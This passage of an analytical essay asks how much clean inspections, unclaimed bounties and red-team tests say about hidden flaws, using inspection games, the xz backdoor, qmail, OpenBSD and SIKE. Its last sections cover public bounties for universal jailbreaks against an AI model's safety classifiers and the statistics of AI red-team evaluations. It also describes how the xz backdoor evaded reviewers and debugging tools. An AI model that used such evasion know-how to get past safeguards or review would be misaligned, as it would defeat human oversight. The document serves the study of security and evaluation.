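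Nuclear inspectors discovered such a gap in the 1990s, when they learned that some countries had undeclared material at undeclared locations. Inspectors had mostly been checking declared stocks at declared sites, and even a perfect check of those could not find material missing from the declarations. The IAEA responded by assessing each country as a whole, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement that strengthened its power to check whether declarations were complete.

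### The xz backdoor

In March 2024, the software developer Andres Freund was investigating why remote logins on some of his Linux machines were using so much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz, a free compression package that many Linux systems include. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that someone had hidden code in xz that tampered with how the SSH login server checks keys. He had not worked out exactly what the code did, but thought it probably let an attacker in.

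Whoever placed the code hid most of it in the project's public repository, scrambled inside files that looked like test data. The line that activated it was only in the release archives, which Linux distributions use to build their packages. A reviewer who read all the ordinary source code in the repository would have found nothing wrong. One who drew files at random might have drawn the test files, but would have seen only what looked like meaningless data. In the IAEA's terms, that reviewer would have selected the defective item without identifying it.

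Testing could easily have missed the code too. It entered the program only when someone built it as a package for certain Linux distributions, and it ran only if the login server started under normal conditions. It also seemed to detect some debugging tools. When Freund first started the server by hand, the slowdown disappeared. The login server doesn't use xz directly, but several distributions had modified the server in a way that brought in the library indirectly, so someone who reviewed either program on its own could have missed the connection.

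An attacker can also respond to what reviewers find. The hidden code in the first release caused crashes and triggered errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory. The next release worked around these problems and made the code harder to analyse. Freund concluded that the person who submitted the changes was either involved or had had their computer badly compromised. He thought the second less likely because that person had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

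Freund found the backdoor because it was slow, and he wasn't looking for one. He said he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. He found it before the affected versions had spread much beyond pre-release Linux distributions. Heartbleed, an accidental flaw, stayed in openly readable code for more than two years, so a deliberately hidden flaw doesn't always last longer than an accidental one.

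The case can't show how often such attacks succeed, because a backdoor that never slowed down a login might still be undiscovered. It does show that reviewers can improve their odds with checks that don't depend on recognising malicious code. Comparing the release archives with the repository would have revealed the extra line, and timing the logins revealed the slowdown. To evade both checks, an attacker would have had to keep the archives identical to the repository and avoid slowing the server down, while also hiding the code from the people reading it.

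## How inspection changes the decision to cheat

The calculations so far have treated the chance of a deliberate flaw as fixed before the review begins. But people considering cheating usually weigh their chance of getting away with it, so the base rate of deliberate flaws depends on how often reviewers look and how good they are at finding flaws. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, point out that this isn't a standard statistical problem. An inspector who wonders whether a factory is polluting a river is wondering about a choice the operator made with the inspector in mind.

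Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, models this situation with inspection games. Researchers first used them in the 1960s to analyse arms control, and later applied them to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

### The simplest inspection game

Suppose a contractor can save money by skipping a required safety test. An inspector, who doesn't know whether the contractor has skipped it, decides whether to examine the work. The inspector pays c to inspect and loses L if a violation goes undetected. An inspection detects a violation with power s, and there are no false alarms. The contractor gains g from an undetected violation and loses b if the inspector detects it. (Where the contractor might hide the violation doesn't matter here, except through its effect on s.)

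Let c = 1, L = 50, g = 1 and b = 4, in thousands of dollars, and let the power be 50%. The average results are:

| | Contractor complies | Contractor violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector examines the work | Inspector −1, contractor 0 | Inspector −26, contractor −1.5 |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, contractor 0 | Inspector −50, contractor +1 |

The −26 is the cost of the inspection plus a 50% chance of losing 50. The −1.5 is a 50% chance of gaining 1 and a 50% chance of losing 4.

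If the inspector always came, the contractor would comply. The inspector would then save money by staying away, the contractor would start to break the rules, and the inspector would come back. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, with probabilities such that neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. This is called a Nash equilibrium.

Let q be the probability of a violation and r the probability of an inspection. An inspection costs c, and it prevents a loss of L if there is a violation and the inspector detects it, which has probability q × s. The inspector is indifferent between inspecting and staying away when:

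c = q × s × L, so q = c / (sL)

A violation brings the contractor g unless the inspector comes and detects it, which has probability r × s. In that case the contractor goes without g and also loses b. The contractor is indifferent when:

g = r × s × (g + b), so r = g / (s(g + b))

With these numbers, contractors violate 4% of the time and inspectors examine 40% of jobs. Inspectors detect half of the violations in the jobs they examine, so a clean inspection lowers the probability of a violation from 4% to about 2%.

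Changing the power now changes the base rate as well:

| Power | Violations | Inspections | Violation after a clean inspection | Inspections that find a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 80% | 6.1% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% | 40% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 100% | 2% | 20% | 0% | 2% |

A clean result is more reassuring from a better inspector, who misses fewer violations and deters more contractors from committing them. The last column, the share of inspections that find a violation, is the same in every row because q = c/(sL), so q × s is always c/L. An inspection costs 1 and finding a violation saves 50, so inspections pay for themselves only if at least one in 50 finds a violation. If more than that did, inspectors would inspect more and contractors would violate less. So even someone who knows every payoff in the game can't infer an inspector's power from the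 share of inspections that find a violation.

The formula for r doesn't hold if the power is below 20%, because a contractor would then profit from violating even if the inspector examined every job. All contractors would violate, so the probability of a violation would still be 100% after a clean inspection by an inspector with 15% power.

### Why heavier penalties may not reduce violations

The formula for the violation rate does not include the contractor's penalty, b. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the inspection rate falls from 40% to 20% and the violation rate stays at 4%. The heavier penalty makes violating unprofitable, so contractors stop. Inspectors then find too little to justify their costs, and they cut back until violating is worth the risk again. A clean inspection still leaves a 2% chance of a violation, but the chance that an inspector detects any given violation drops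 from 20% to 10%.

The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). He compares someone without an umbrella who stays at home because it may rain with a driver in a hurry who decides whether to speed when the police may be patrolling. Unlike the weather, the police respond to what people do. Tsebelis uses the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating the driver's problem like the umbrella problem. A year later he applied the argument to criminals and the police in *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime* (1990).

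If the inspector loses 100 instead of 50 from an undetected violation, violations fall to 2% and the inspection rate stays at 40%. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015), the sociologist Heiko Rauhut uses the term "strategic incentive effect" for this pattern, in which each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) object in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that the result depends on narrow assumptions. It fails when the policy-maker moves first. If an agency fixes its inspection rate at 30% before contractors decide, all of them will violate when the penalty is 4 and none will when it is 6. When both sides decide at the same time, the result holds only if they choose from a few separate options and the change in payoffs is small enough. In the example above, cutting the penalty from 4 to 2 raises the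 inspection rate to 67% and leaves the violation rate unchanged. Cutting it to 0.5 makes violating profitable even under constant inspection, and the violation rate rises from 4% to 100%.

The result also requires that the inspector's payoff not depend on the penalty. If the inspector's agency keeps a fine of F from each contractor it catches, a detection is worth L + F to the inspector, and the violation rate becomes c/(s(L + F)). A fine of 50 would halve violations to 2%. If the agency has to pay for the punishment, as a government pays for prisons, heavier penalties would increase violations. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) split Tsebelis's payoffs into their parts, rebuilt them from empirical studies, and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. These objections seem convincing, because real inspectors' payoffs are rarely independent of the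 penalty.

### When inspections can run out

An inspector often has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period. In 1962 the mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed this problem for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. He had in mind agreements that limit military production, and nuclear test bans under which inspectors would investigate some of the recorded seismic events.

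Dresher's game has n periods and m inspections. The inspected party can violate once, sees each inspection as it happens, and so knows how many remain. An inspection always detects a violation in the same period and never detects an earlier one. In the simplest version, the inspector gains 1 for a detected violation, loses 1 for an undetected one, and gets 0 if there is no violation.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The results for the inspector depend on what both sides do in the first period:

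| First period | Contractor complies | Contractor violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The −1 at the top left arises because the inspector has no visits left, so the contractor can safely violate in the second period. The 0 arises because the inspector still has a visit and will certainly use it, so the contractor complies. Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects in the first period. The contractor is indifferent when both columns give the same average:

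−p = p − (1 − p), so p = 1/3

The same calculation for the rows gives a one-third chance that the contractor violates in the first period. The inspector's average result is −1/3.

In this game, if the inspector visits in the first period and finds nothing, the contractor has complied so far but will certainly violate in the second. If the inspector waits and finds nothing in the second period, there is a one-third chance that the contractor violated in the first. On average, there is a violation in five games out of nine, and the inspector detects one of those five. If the inspector has found nothing by the end, the probability that there was a violation is 50%, only slightly lower than the 56% at the start.

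Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the game for any number of periods and inspections. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m things out of n. With Dresher's payoffs and one possible violation, the inspector's average result is:

−C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

For two periods and one inspection, this gives −1/3 again. Over ten periods, it gives −0.82 with one inspection, −0.20 with five and −0.001 with nine. An inspector who can inspect only once should be equally likely to do so in each period except the last, and twice as likely in the last. An unused inspection is valuable because the contractor has to worry about it.

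Von Stengel also allows several violations with different rewards. A country might steal nuclear material in stages, for instance, and gain most from the theft that completes a bomb. Von Stengel proves that if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the best inspection plan depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. So the inspector doesn't need to know how far the thefts have gone, which helps because they normally can't tell what happened in the periods without a visit.

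Dresher assumed perfect inspections, but Rothenstein and Zamir let the inspector make mistakes. In their model, she makes one secret visit to a factory during a fixed interval, and a perfect inspection takes place at the end. The operator can start polluting at any time and benefits for as long as nobody notices. When false alarms are very rare, the operator starts polluting at once with probability e^(−s), where s is the chance that the visit detects pollution already under way. On average, pollution goes unnoticed for the same fraction of the interval, which is 37% even if the visit always detects it and 61% if the visit detects it half the time. A false alarm makes things worse, because it reveals that the inspector has used her only visit, and the operator immediately starts to pollute.

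### Announcing the inspection rate

The inspector in the first game can do much better by making a binding promise. Without one, the inspector's average cost is $2,000 per job, equal to a 4% chance of losing $50,000. Suppose the inspector promises to inspect a random 41% of jobs, and contractors believe it. Violating now costs a contractor slightly more on average than it brings in, so none do. The inspector pays only for the inspections, which average $410 per job.

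Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter in the book *Compliance Quantified*, stresses that the inspector must make the announcement credibly and in advance. Credibility is hard to maintain because once contractors comply, every inspection comes back clean, and a manager looking for savings will see $410 per job spent on finding nothing. If the manager cuts the inspection rate to 39% and contractors learn of it, all of them will violate.

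An inspector can commit in advance to inspection probabilities, an idea Michael Maschler introduced into inspection games in 1966. He imagined a roulette wheel whose odds the other side could check. Von Stengel shows that in the sequential game the inspector should use the same probabilities as without the commitment, and that the inspected party then complies as long as any inspections remain. In the two-period example, the probability of a violation drops from 56% to 33%. The remaining violations all happen after the inspector has used the one available visit. A treaty could avoid this by fixing the frequency of inspections instead of their number, a variant that von Stengel suggests for future work.

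False alarms raise the inspection rate that the inspector has to announce. If inspectors wrongly penalise 10% of the compliant contractors they visit, with the same penalty of 4, contractors who comply also face an expected penalty, and the break-even inspection rate rises from 40% to about 48%. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study announced inspections with false alarms and conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party will still comply.

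Suppose the inspector announces an inspection rate before the contractor decides whether to violate. If that rate deters everyone, a violation was already very unlikely before the inspection, and finding nothing hardly changes that. Confidence depends instead on whether the contractor has the incentives that the inspector assumed. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of this and thinks that otherwise the contractor would certainly violate. If an inspection with a 50% chance of detecting a violation finds nothing, the probability of a violation falls from 10% to 5.3%. If the reviewer instead studied the contractor's finances and became 99% sure, the probability would be 1% without any inspection.

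That assumption could be wrong in several ways. Contractors act on what they believe about the inspector, so if they think the power is 30%, they will violate at an announced inspection rate of 41% even if the power is really 50%. Some contractors may also have more to gain. At that rate and a power of 50%, anyone whose gain is more than about a quarter of the penalty will violate. Only certain detection deters someone who has nothing to lose from being caught, which may be nearly true of a suicide bomber.

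### How people behave in inspection games

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the claim about penalties on 196 people in a laboratory at the University of Leipzig. The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and each of the others could check on one potential thief. The groups changed in each of the 30 rounds. A theft brought in 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Checking cost 5 points and always revealed a theft, and catching one earned 10 points. The table shows the equilibrium rates and the range of typical results, which covers the middle half of the rounds in each of two versions of the experiment.

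| | Light penalty, predicted | Light penalty, observed | Heavy penalty, predicted | Heavy penalty, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 50% | 54–72% | 50% | 33–52% |
| Inspections | 83% | 48–64% | 20% | 31–56% |

The heavier penalty reduced inspections, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but it also reduced thefts. The inspectors reacted too little to the change in penalty. They checked so rarely under the light penalty that stealing was profitable on average, and so often under the heavy one that stealing lost money. The thieves responded to this, but at least a third of them usually went on stealing at a loss.

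Rauhut and Junker tried to explain the results with simulated players who knew nothing about their opponents' payoffs and relied on the average of their own experience. When these players made no mistakes, the rates of theft and inspection fluctuated around the equilibrium. This answers a common doubt about the theory, because it means people needn't work out the formulas to end up near the predicted rates. When about half of each decision was random, the simulated rates were close to those in the laboratory. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are imperfect strategists. The simulation supports this, but they chose the amount of randomness that fitted best, so another kind of mistake might fit the data equally well.

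People who deal with each other repeatedly can depart further from the equilibrium. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015), participants played employers, who could inspect, and employees, who could shirk. In the equilibrium of a single round, the inspection and shirking rates are both 75%. Employers inspected 70% of the time, but employees shirked only 46% of the time.

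In other versions, employers could pay to punish or reward an employee after an inspection. A selfish employer would never spend money on this in a single round, so single-round theory predicts no change. Shirking fell to 29% with either tool. It fell to 15% when employers could give rewards without inspecting first, but removing the inspection requirement did not make punishment more effective. Theory allows more cooperation when the game continues. An employee may work in most rounds while the employer never inspects, because both know that if either breaks this arrangement, they will return to the single-round equilibrium. An auditor who estimates the base rate of cheating from the payoffs of one transaction may therefore set it too high for a supplier who hopes for years of further business.

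Rauhut and Junker list three field studies that found punishment had no effect on crime and three that found it did. The first group includes a 2003 review by Anthony Doob and Cheryl Webster, subtitled "Accepting the Null Hypothesis". A finding of no effect would fit Tsebelis's theory, but it could also arise because offenders don't know the penalties or because the studies were too weak to detect a modest effect. Researchers could separate Tsebelis's explanation from the other two by checking whether the police inspected less after penalties rose.

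## Unclaimed bounties and long exposure to attack

Many software companies encourage people to search for flaws by offering a bounty, a reward for anyone who reports one. Some treat an unclaimed bounty as proof that their product is sound.

Someone will claim the prize only if a person able to find the flaw searches for it, succeeds, and then reports it instead of keeping it or selling it. Suppose a program has a flaw. There is a 50% chance that someone able searches, a 60% chance that this person finds the flaw and a 50% chance that he or she then reports it. The chance that someone claims the prize is:

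0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%

When a flaw exists, the prize still goes unclaimed 85% of the time. If the probability of a flaw was 30% beforehand, an unclaimed prize lowers it only to 27%.

A bounty reveals a flaw only if able people search for it, find it and report it, so the chance of revealing it can't be higher than the chance of any one of these steps. If able people were certain to search and succeed, but half of them sold what they found, the miss rate would still be 50%. Waiting longer may not help, because a prize too small to interest anyone able this year will probably be too small next year. In that case, a second unclaimed year adds little evidence to the first.

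How likely someone is to report a flaw depends on what else they could do with it. In 2013 Yahoo was paying $12.50 per flaw, as a discount code for its shop, which sold company T-shirts and cups. Wheeler (2013) quotes the head of a security firm who called this a bad joke, because researchers could easily sell such flaws on the black market for much more. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a mailing-list reply, points out that someone who breaks a product in a contest held before it goes on sale may earn far more by waiting until customers are using it.

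### A price for a flaw

A bounty may still indicate how expensive a flaw is to find. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a product's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. The developer offers a fixed reward for every new flaw, fixes each one and continues until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward could profit by reporting it, so once the reports stop, the developer can claim that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward.

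The method can also set an upper limit on the cost of breaking a competitor's product. If a company buys a working attack on its rival's software for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so breaking that software costs at most $5,000. To avoid overpaying, Schechter suggests starting with a low reward and raising it over time. The person who can find a flaw most cheaply can't wait for the reward to grow much, because somebody else would claim it first. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) argued that such a scheme is an auction and used auction theory to improve its design.

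Schechter claims that any remaining flaw would be expensive to find, which is weaker than claiming that none exists. The claim also depends on searchers knowing about the offer, trusting the company to pay and being able to judge their own chances. Suppose a thorough search costs a researcher $10,000 in time, and he thinks he has a 5% chance of finding a flaw. He will search for the money only if the reward is above $200,000. If the product has a good reputation, he will estimate lower chances and want a larger reward, so a bounty that stays unclaimed can discourage the searches that would make it informative.

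An attacker's cost per theft also depends on how often he can use the flaw. Schechter suggests that a system costing $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, but only if the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An attacker with a flaw in a popular program can use it against thousands of victims.

### Why cracking contests can mislead

Schneier (1998), in his cryptography newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, criticized contests in which companies offer a prize for breaking a product and then advertise its survival. He made three objections, each concerning a different way a search can have low power.

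Schneier's main complaint about contests was that their rules were unfair. Professional code-breakers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they count any weakness as a finding. Contest organisers often publish one encrypted message, keep the method secret and pay only for the full text. In the 1980s the designers of an encryption algorithm called FEAL ran such a contest and nobody won, although cryptographers have since broken the algorithm repeatedly. Secrecy can also protect a bad design for years. Schneier lists several widely used systems, including the cipher on DVDs, that researchers broke within months of learning how they worked.

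He also objected that nobody controls the search in a contest. If ten people each spend 100 hours on it, they may have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or they may all have tried the same attacks. Outsiders also don't know whether any of them was competent.

Prizes are usually too small for the work involved. At $125 an hour, which Schneier considered a conservative rate in 1998, $10,000 pays for two weeks' work and a million dollars pays for about four years. The searcher may also find nothing, or lose to someone faster. Schneier compares these contests to offering $10,000 to the first person who breaks into his house and steals a book. If nobody claims the money, perhaps no competent burglar heard about the offer, or one got in and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take.

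Schneier and Schechter disagree less than it seems. Schechter's scheme pays for any flaw, repeatedly, and raises the price until somebody responds. This addresses much of Schneier's complaint about rules and prizes, but not his complaint about control, since the developer still can't see who searched. Schneier judges a system's trustworthiness by how much expert analysis it has had, which is a better guide than a contest but can also fail.

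### Prizes for breaking encryption

Schneier made an exception for the factoring contests run by RSA, a security company whose encryption method depends on how hard it is to split large numbers into their prime factors. The company offered prizes of up to $200,000 for factoring particular numbers. Schneier thought these contests worked because researchers were already interested in factoring, and the prizes only drew attention to it.

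The RSA numbers also came in a range of sizes, and researchers factored progressively larger ones, including a 576-bit number in 2003 and a 640-bit one in 2005. RSA withdrew the remaining prizes in 2007, but by 2020 researchers had publicly factored numbers from the list as large as 829 bits. When people keep claiming the easier prizes, a lack of able searchers is probably not why the hardest ones remain unclaimed. The results also showed how quickly the methods were improving, which was a better guide than expert opinion. According to Schneier's *Essays* (1998), the mathematics writer Martin Gardner wrote in 1977 that numbers of 129 digits would never be factored, but researchers factored one in 1994.

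A range of prizes measures progress with known methods, and SIKE shows what it can miss. SIKE was an encryption scheme meant to resist future quantum computers, and it was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST. In June 2021, Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* offered $5,000 and $50,000 for breaking two deliberately weak versions. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto broke the smaller one that August, using by their own account slightly less than ten years of processor time spread over many machines. The larger prize remained unclaimed for another eleven months, which seemed to fit the expected difficulty.

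Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru claimed the bounty in July 2022. They report in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that their program broke the smaller version of the challenge in about four minutes on a single processor core and the larger one in about six. It also broke SIKE at full strength, taking 62 minutes for the weakest version proposed for real use and less than 21 hours for the strongest. The attack used information that the two parties exchange openly during the protocol and a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997.

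The theorem was therefore available for the whole life of the scheme. StatNano (2022) quotes the cryptographer Chris Peikert, who said that attacks on SIKE and the method behind it had made essentially no progress for 11 to 12 years before achieving a total break. He said a serious attack usually comes soon after a proposal starts to attract attention, or after a series of partial results. In Quanta Magazine's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022), the mathematician Steven Galbraith called the break "quite a shock". Castryck and Decru learned just before publishing that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were working on related ideas, so others might soon have found the attack.

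After eleven years without a break, the chance of one in the twelfth was 1/12, or about 8%, under the prior of complete ignorance that Littlewood and Strigini used for software. By that estimate, the break was unlikely but not astonishing. About six months before SIKE was broken, researchers had demonstrated an attack on Rainbow, a signature scheme that had also reached the competition's third round, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2022). Neither attack needed a quantum computer or affected the four schemes that NIST had selected.

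The $50,000 prize may even have been a fair lower bound on what Schechter calls the cost to break, because that includes the cost of discovering the flaw. But the flaw had to be discovered only once. After Castryck and Decru published their program, anyone could break the scheme with about an hour of computing.

### The qmail guarantee

In March 1997 the mathematician Daniel J. Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in the latest version of qmail, his program for delivering email. At Schneier's rate that would have paid for four hours' work. The offer probably attracted more attention than the sum suggests, because Bernstein had staked his reputation on it and anyone could read the code. *The qmail security guarantee* reports that a group of users added a $1,000 prize for one year, which nobody claimed. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail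 1.0* (2007), Bernstein raised his own offer to $1,000 and wrote that nobody had found any security holes. By then more than a million mail servers were running the program.

In May 2005 Georgi Guninski reported three flaws that could arise when qmail handled extremely large amounts of data on 64-bit machines. Bernstein denied that they mattered, arguing that nobody gave gigabytes of memory to each copy of the program that receives mail.

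Fifteen years later the security company Qualys came across the same flaws while auditing the program. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) reports that every package the company examined strictly limited the memory of the part that receives mail, as Bernstein had assumed. But the flaws also affected the part that delivers mail to local users, and none of the packages limited that part's memory. Qualys built an attack that worked against the default installation on Debian, a version of Linux, and let a remote attacker run commands as almost any user except the administrator.

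Bernstein answered that he ran every part of qmail under a memory limit and recommended that others do the same. When Guninski asked whether Bernstein had paid Qualys the prize, the company replied in *Re: Remote Code Execution in qmail* (2020) that he had not, because he regarded the problem as a vulnerability in the operating system's startup scripts, not in qmail. Debian disagreed, and its advisory, *netqmail security update* (Bonaccorso, 2020), describes multiple vulnerabilities in qmail that could let an attacker execute code.

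In this case an able person searched, found the flaws and reported them, but the prize still went unpaid. The product at the start of this section therefore needs another factor, the probability that the sponsor accepts the report. Bernstein's rules had always excluded problems outside qmail and attacks that only stop the service, so people could honestly disagree about whether these flaws qualified. But users cared whether an attacker could take over their accounts, and those who had installed Debian's package were vulnerable to this.

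The long exposure to attack was a better guide to qmail's quality than to whether it had flaws. Bernstein counted fourteen security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail program, in 1996 and 1997 alone. Choosing qmail over Sendmail because of qmail's record was a good decision, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that qmail had no flaws.

### Did OpenBSD become safer with age?

A single program's record is hard to interpret because the number of reports depends on both how many flaws it has and how hard people search. Ozment and Schechter asked in *Milk or Wine* whether a system gets safer as people find and fix its flaws. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, and collected every vulnerability reported in it between May 1998 and November 2005. They then read old versions of the code and worked out when each flaw had entered the system.

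Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the version released in May 1998, even though the developers had already done an extensive security audit and repaired many flaws. Half of those 87 took at least 2.6 years to find. The old flaws still mattered because at least 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the first.

Reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models of the decline, and only one fitted acceptably. It estimated that people had found about 68% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42. It also estimated that the rate at the end of the study was 0.024 reports a day, or one every six weeks. At that rate there is a 49% chance of a month without a report, so a month without one in late 2005 would not have been surprising even if dozens of flaws remained.

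The decline in reports is good evidence that the old code was getting safer only if people were still searching as hard. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that the reports don't record how many people looked, for how long or how skilfully. If half of the searchers had lost interest, reports would have dropped by about half without any improvement in the code. In an earlier study of other systems, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws at a constant rate for long periods. Ozment and Schechter had better dates for when each flaw was introduced, but OpenBSD, the system they studied, may be unusual.

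*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, supports an earlier study of OpenBSD. It extended that study to 22 years and added nine years of the web browser Firefox. It found that both became less vulnerable with time, but today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. A long record of exposure therefore gives evidence mainly about the old code and very little about last month's changes.

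### A bounty on an AI model's safeguards

Organisers can avoid some of these problems by counting the people who search and the hours they spend. Anthropic did this in a test of its constitutional classifiers, programs that check a language model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material, such as help with chemical weapons. The company offered outsiders up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the protected model answer a whole set of forbidden questions.

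*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over about two months attacking a system, and none found a method that worked on all ten questions. The version they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built another that refused far fewer.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the improved system online for a week and invited the public to get past eight questions. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people got past all eight, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The company paid out $55,000.

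The results are compatible with two equally strong systems, though the second may have been weaker. Suppose that a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find on average, as the demonstration suggests, and that successes arrive at random. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then e^(−3,000/3,700), or 44%, so a clean result in the first test was nearly as likely as not even if its system was no stronger than the second. The participants also differed, since the demonstration was open to anyone, and a single success is a very imprecise measure of difficulty.

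### When a new kind of searcher arrives

Long exposure to attack is evidence against the presence of flaws that past searchers were able to find. A flaw they could rarely find may have survived decades of attention, so the past rate of discovery can be a poor forecast if someone invents a different way to search.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave companies and organisations that maintain important software access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It published several examples from open-source code:

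| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | Crash a machine remotely | Fixed |
| FreeBSD, a related operating system | 17 years | Take control of a machine that shares files over a network | Fixed, with an official security advisory |
| FFmpeg, a video library | 16 years | Corrupt the program's memory with a crafted video | Fixed |

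The maintainers' repairs are the best evidence that these flaws were real, and FreeBSD's advisory credits Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who used Claude. The evidence was weaker for Anthropic's larger claim that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote that more than 99% of them were still unpatched, so outsiders couldn't check most of the total when it was announced.

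The OpenBSD flaw dates from about the start of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. It remained in one of the most carefully reviewed operating systems throughout that period and for two more decades. Anthropic reported that automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw, much as ordinary messages had run Heartbleed's faulty line without exposing it.

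The company said the search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $20,000 for about a thousand runs of the model. That figure is an upper bound on the cost to break OpenBSD in Schechter's sense, at least for an attacker who only wants to crash it, but it excludes the cost of the staff who set up the search and checked the results.

A better search method can raise the chance that someone finds a flaw without changing the chance that one exists. Suppose that after decades of exposure there is an 8% chance that a program has a serious flaw, and that the old methods would have a 0.5% chance of finding it in any given year. The chance that somebody finds a flaw next year is then 0.04%. If a new method would find it half the time, that chance rises to 4%, although the chance that the flaw exists is still 8%. If the new method then finds old flaws in similar programs, the 8% estimate was probably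 too low.

A clean result from the new method is also stronger evidence. If its users search the program and find nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 8% to about 4%, while another clean year with the old methods would leave it at almost exactly 8%. However, the 50% chance of finding a flaw if one exists is an assumption. Anthropic's examples show that the model can find flaws that people and older tools missed, but they don't include the flaws that the model missed too.

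## Tests of AI models that find nothing wrong

Developers usually test a language model before release by sending it prompts that ask for something dangerous and counting the harmful answers. In this section, a flaw means any harmful behaviour or dangerous ability that a test is meant to reveal. Developers cite tests that find no flaws as evidence that a model is safe enough to release, and regulators have begun to rely on such results too.

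### What 520 harmless answers show

AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 0.6% on its harm rate, the share of such prompts that it would answer harmfully. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much this result should change the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur compares an unsafe model, with a harm rate of p, to an acceptable one, with a harm rate of r × p. The main examples set r to one half, because safety reports most often claim that a new model has halved the harm rate. If the answers are independent, then:

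likelihood ratio of n harmless answers = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the most that a single result can change the odds within a given testing budget. A fixed set of prompts gives its strongest evidence of safety when every answer is harmless, so the likelihood ratio for that result is the ceiling on evidence of safety. Rescoring or reformatting the same answers can't raise it.

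Suppose the unsafe model has a harm rate of 0.1% and the acceptable one 0.05%. The unsafe model has a 59% chance of answering all 520 prompts harmlessly, and the acceptable one a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77, so someone who thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of the unsafe one from 50% to 44%. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

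| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Likelihood ratio after 520 harmless answers | Harmless answers needed to halve the odds | Harmless answers needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Each time the harm rate drops by a factor of ten, the tester needs ten times as many prompts. Kaur assumes that a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. With that many prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the unsafe model's harm rate is below about one in 72,000. The most catastrophic kinds of harm may be this rare, but nobody has good measurements. A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers as harmful can help, because it raises the rate the test has to detect.

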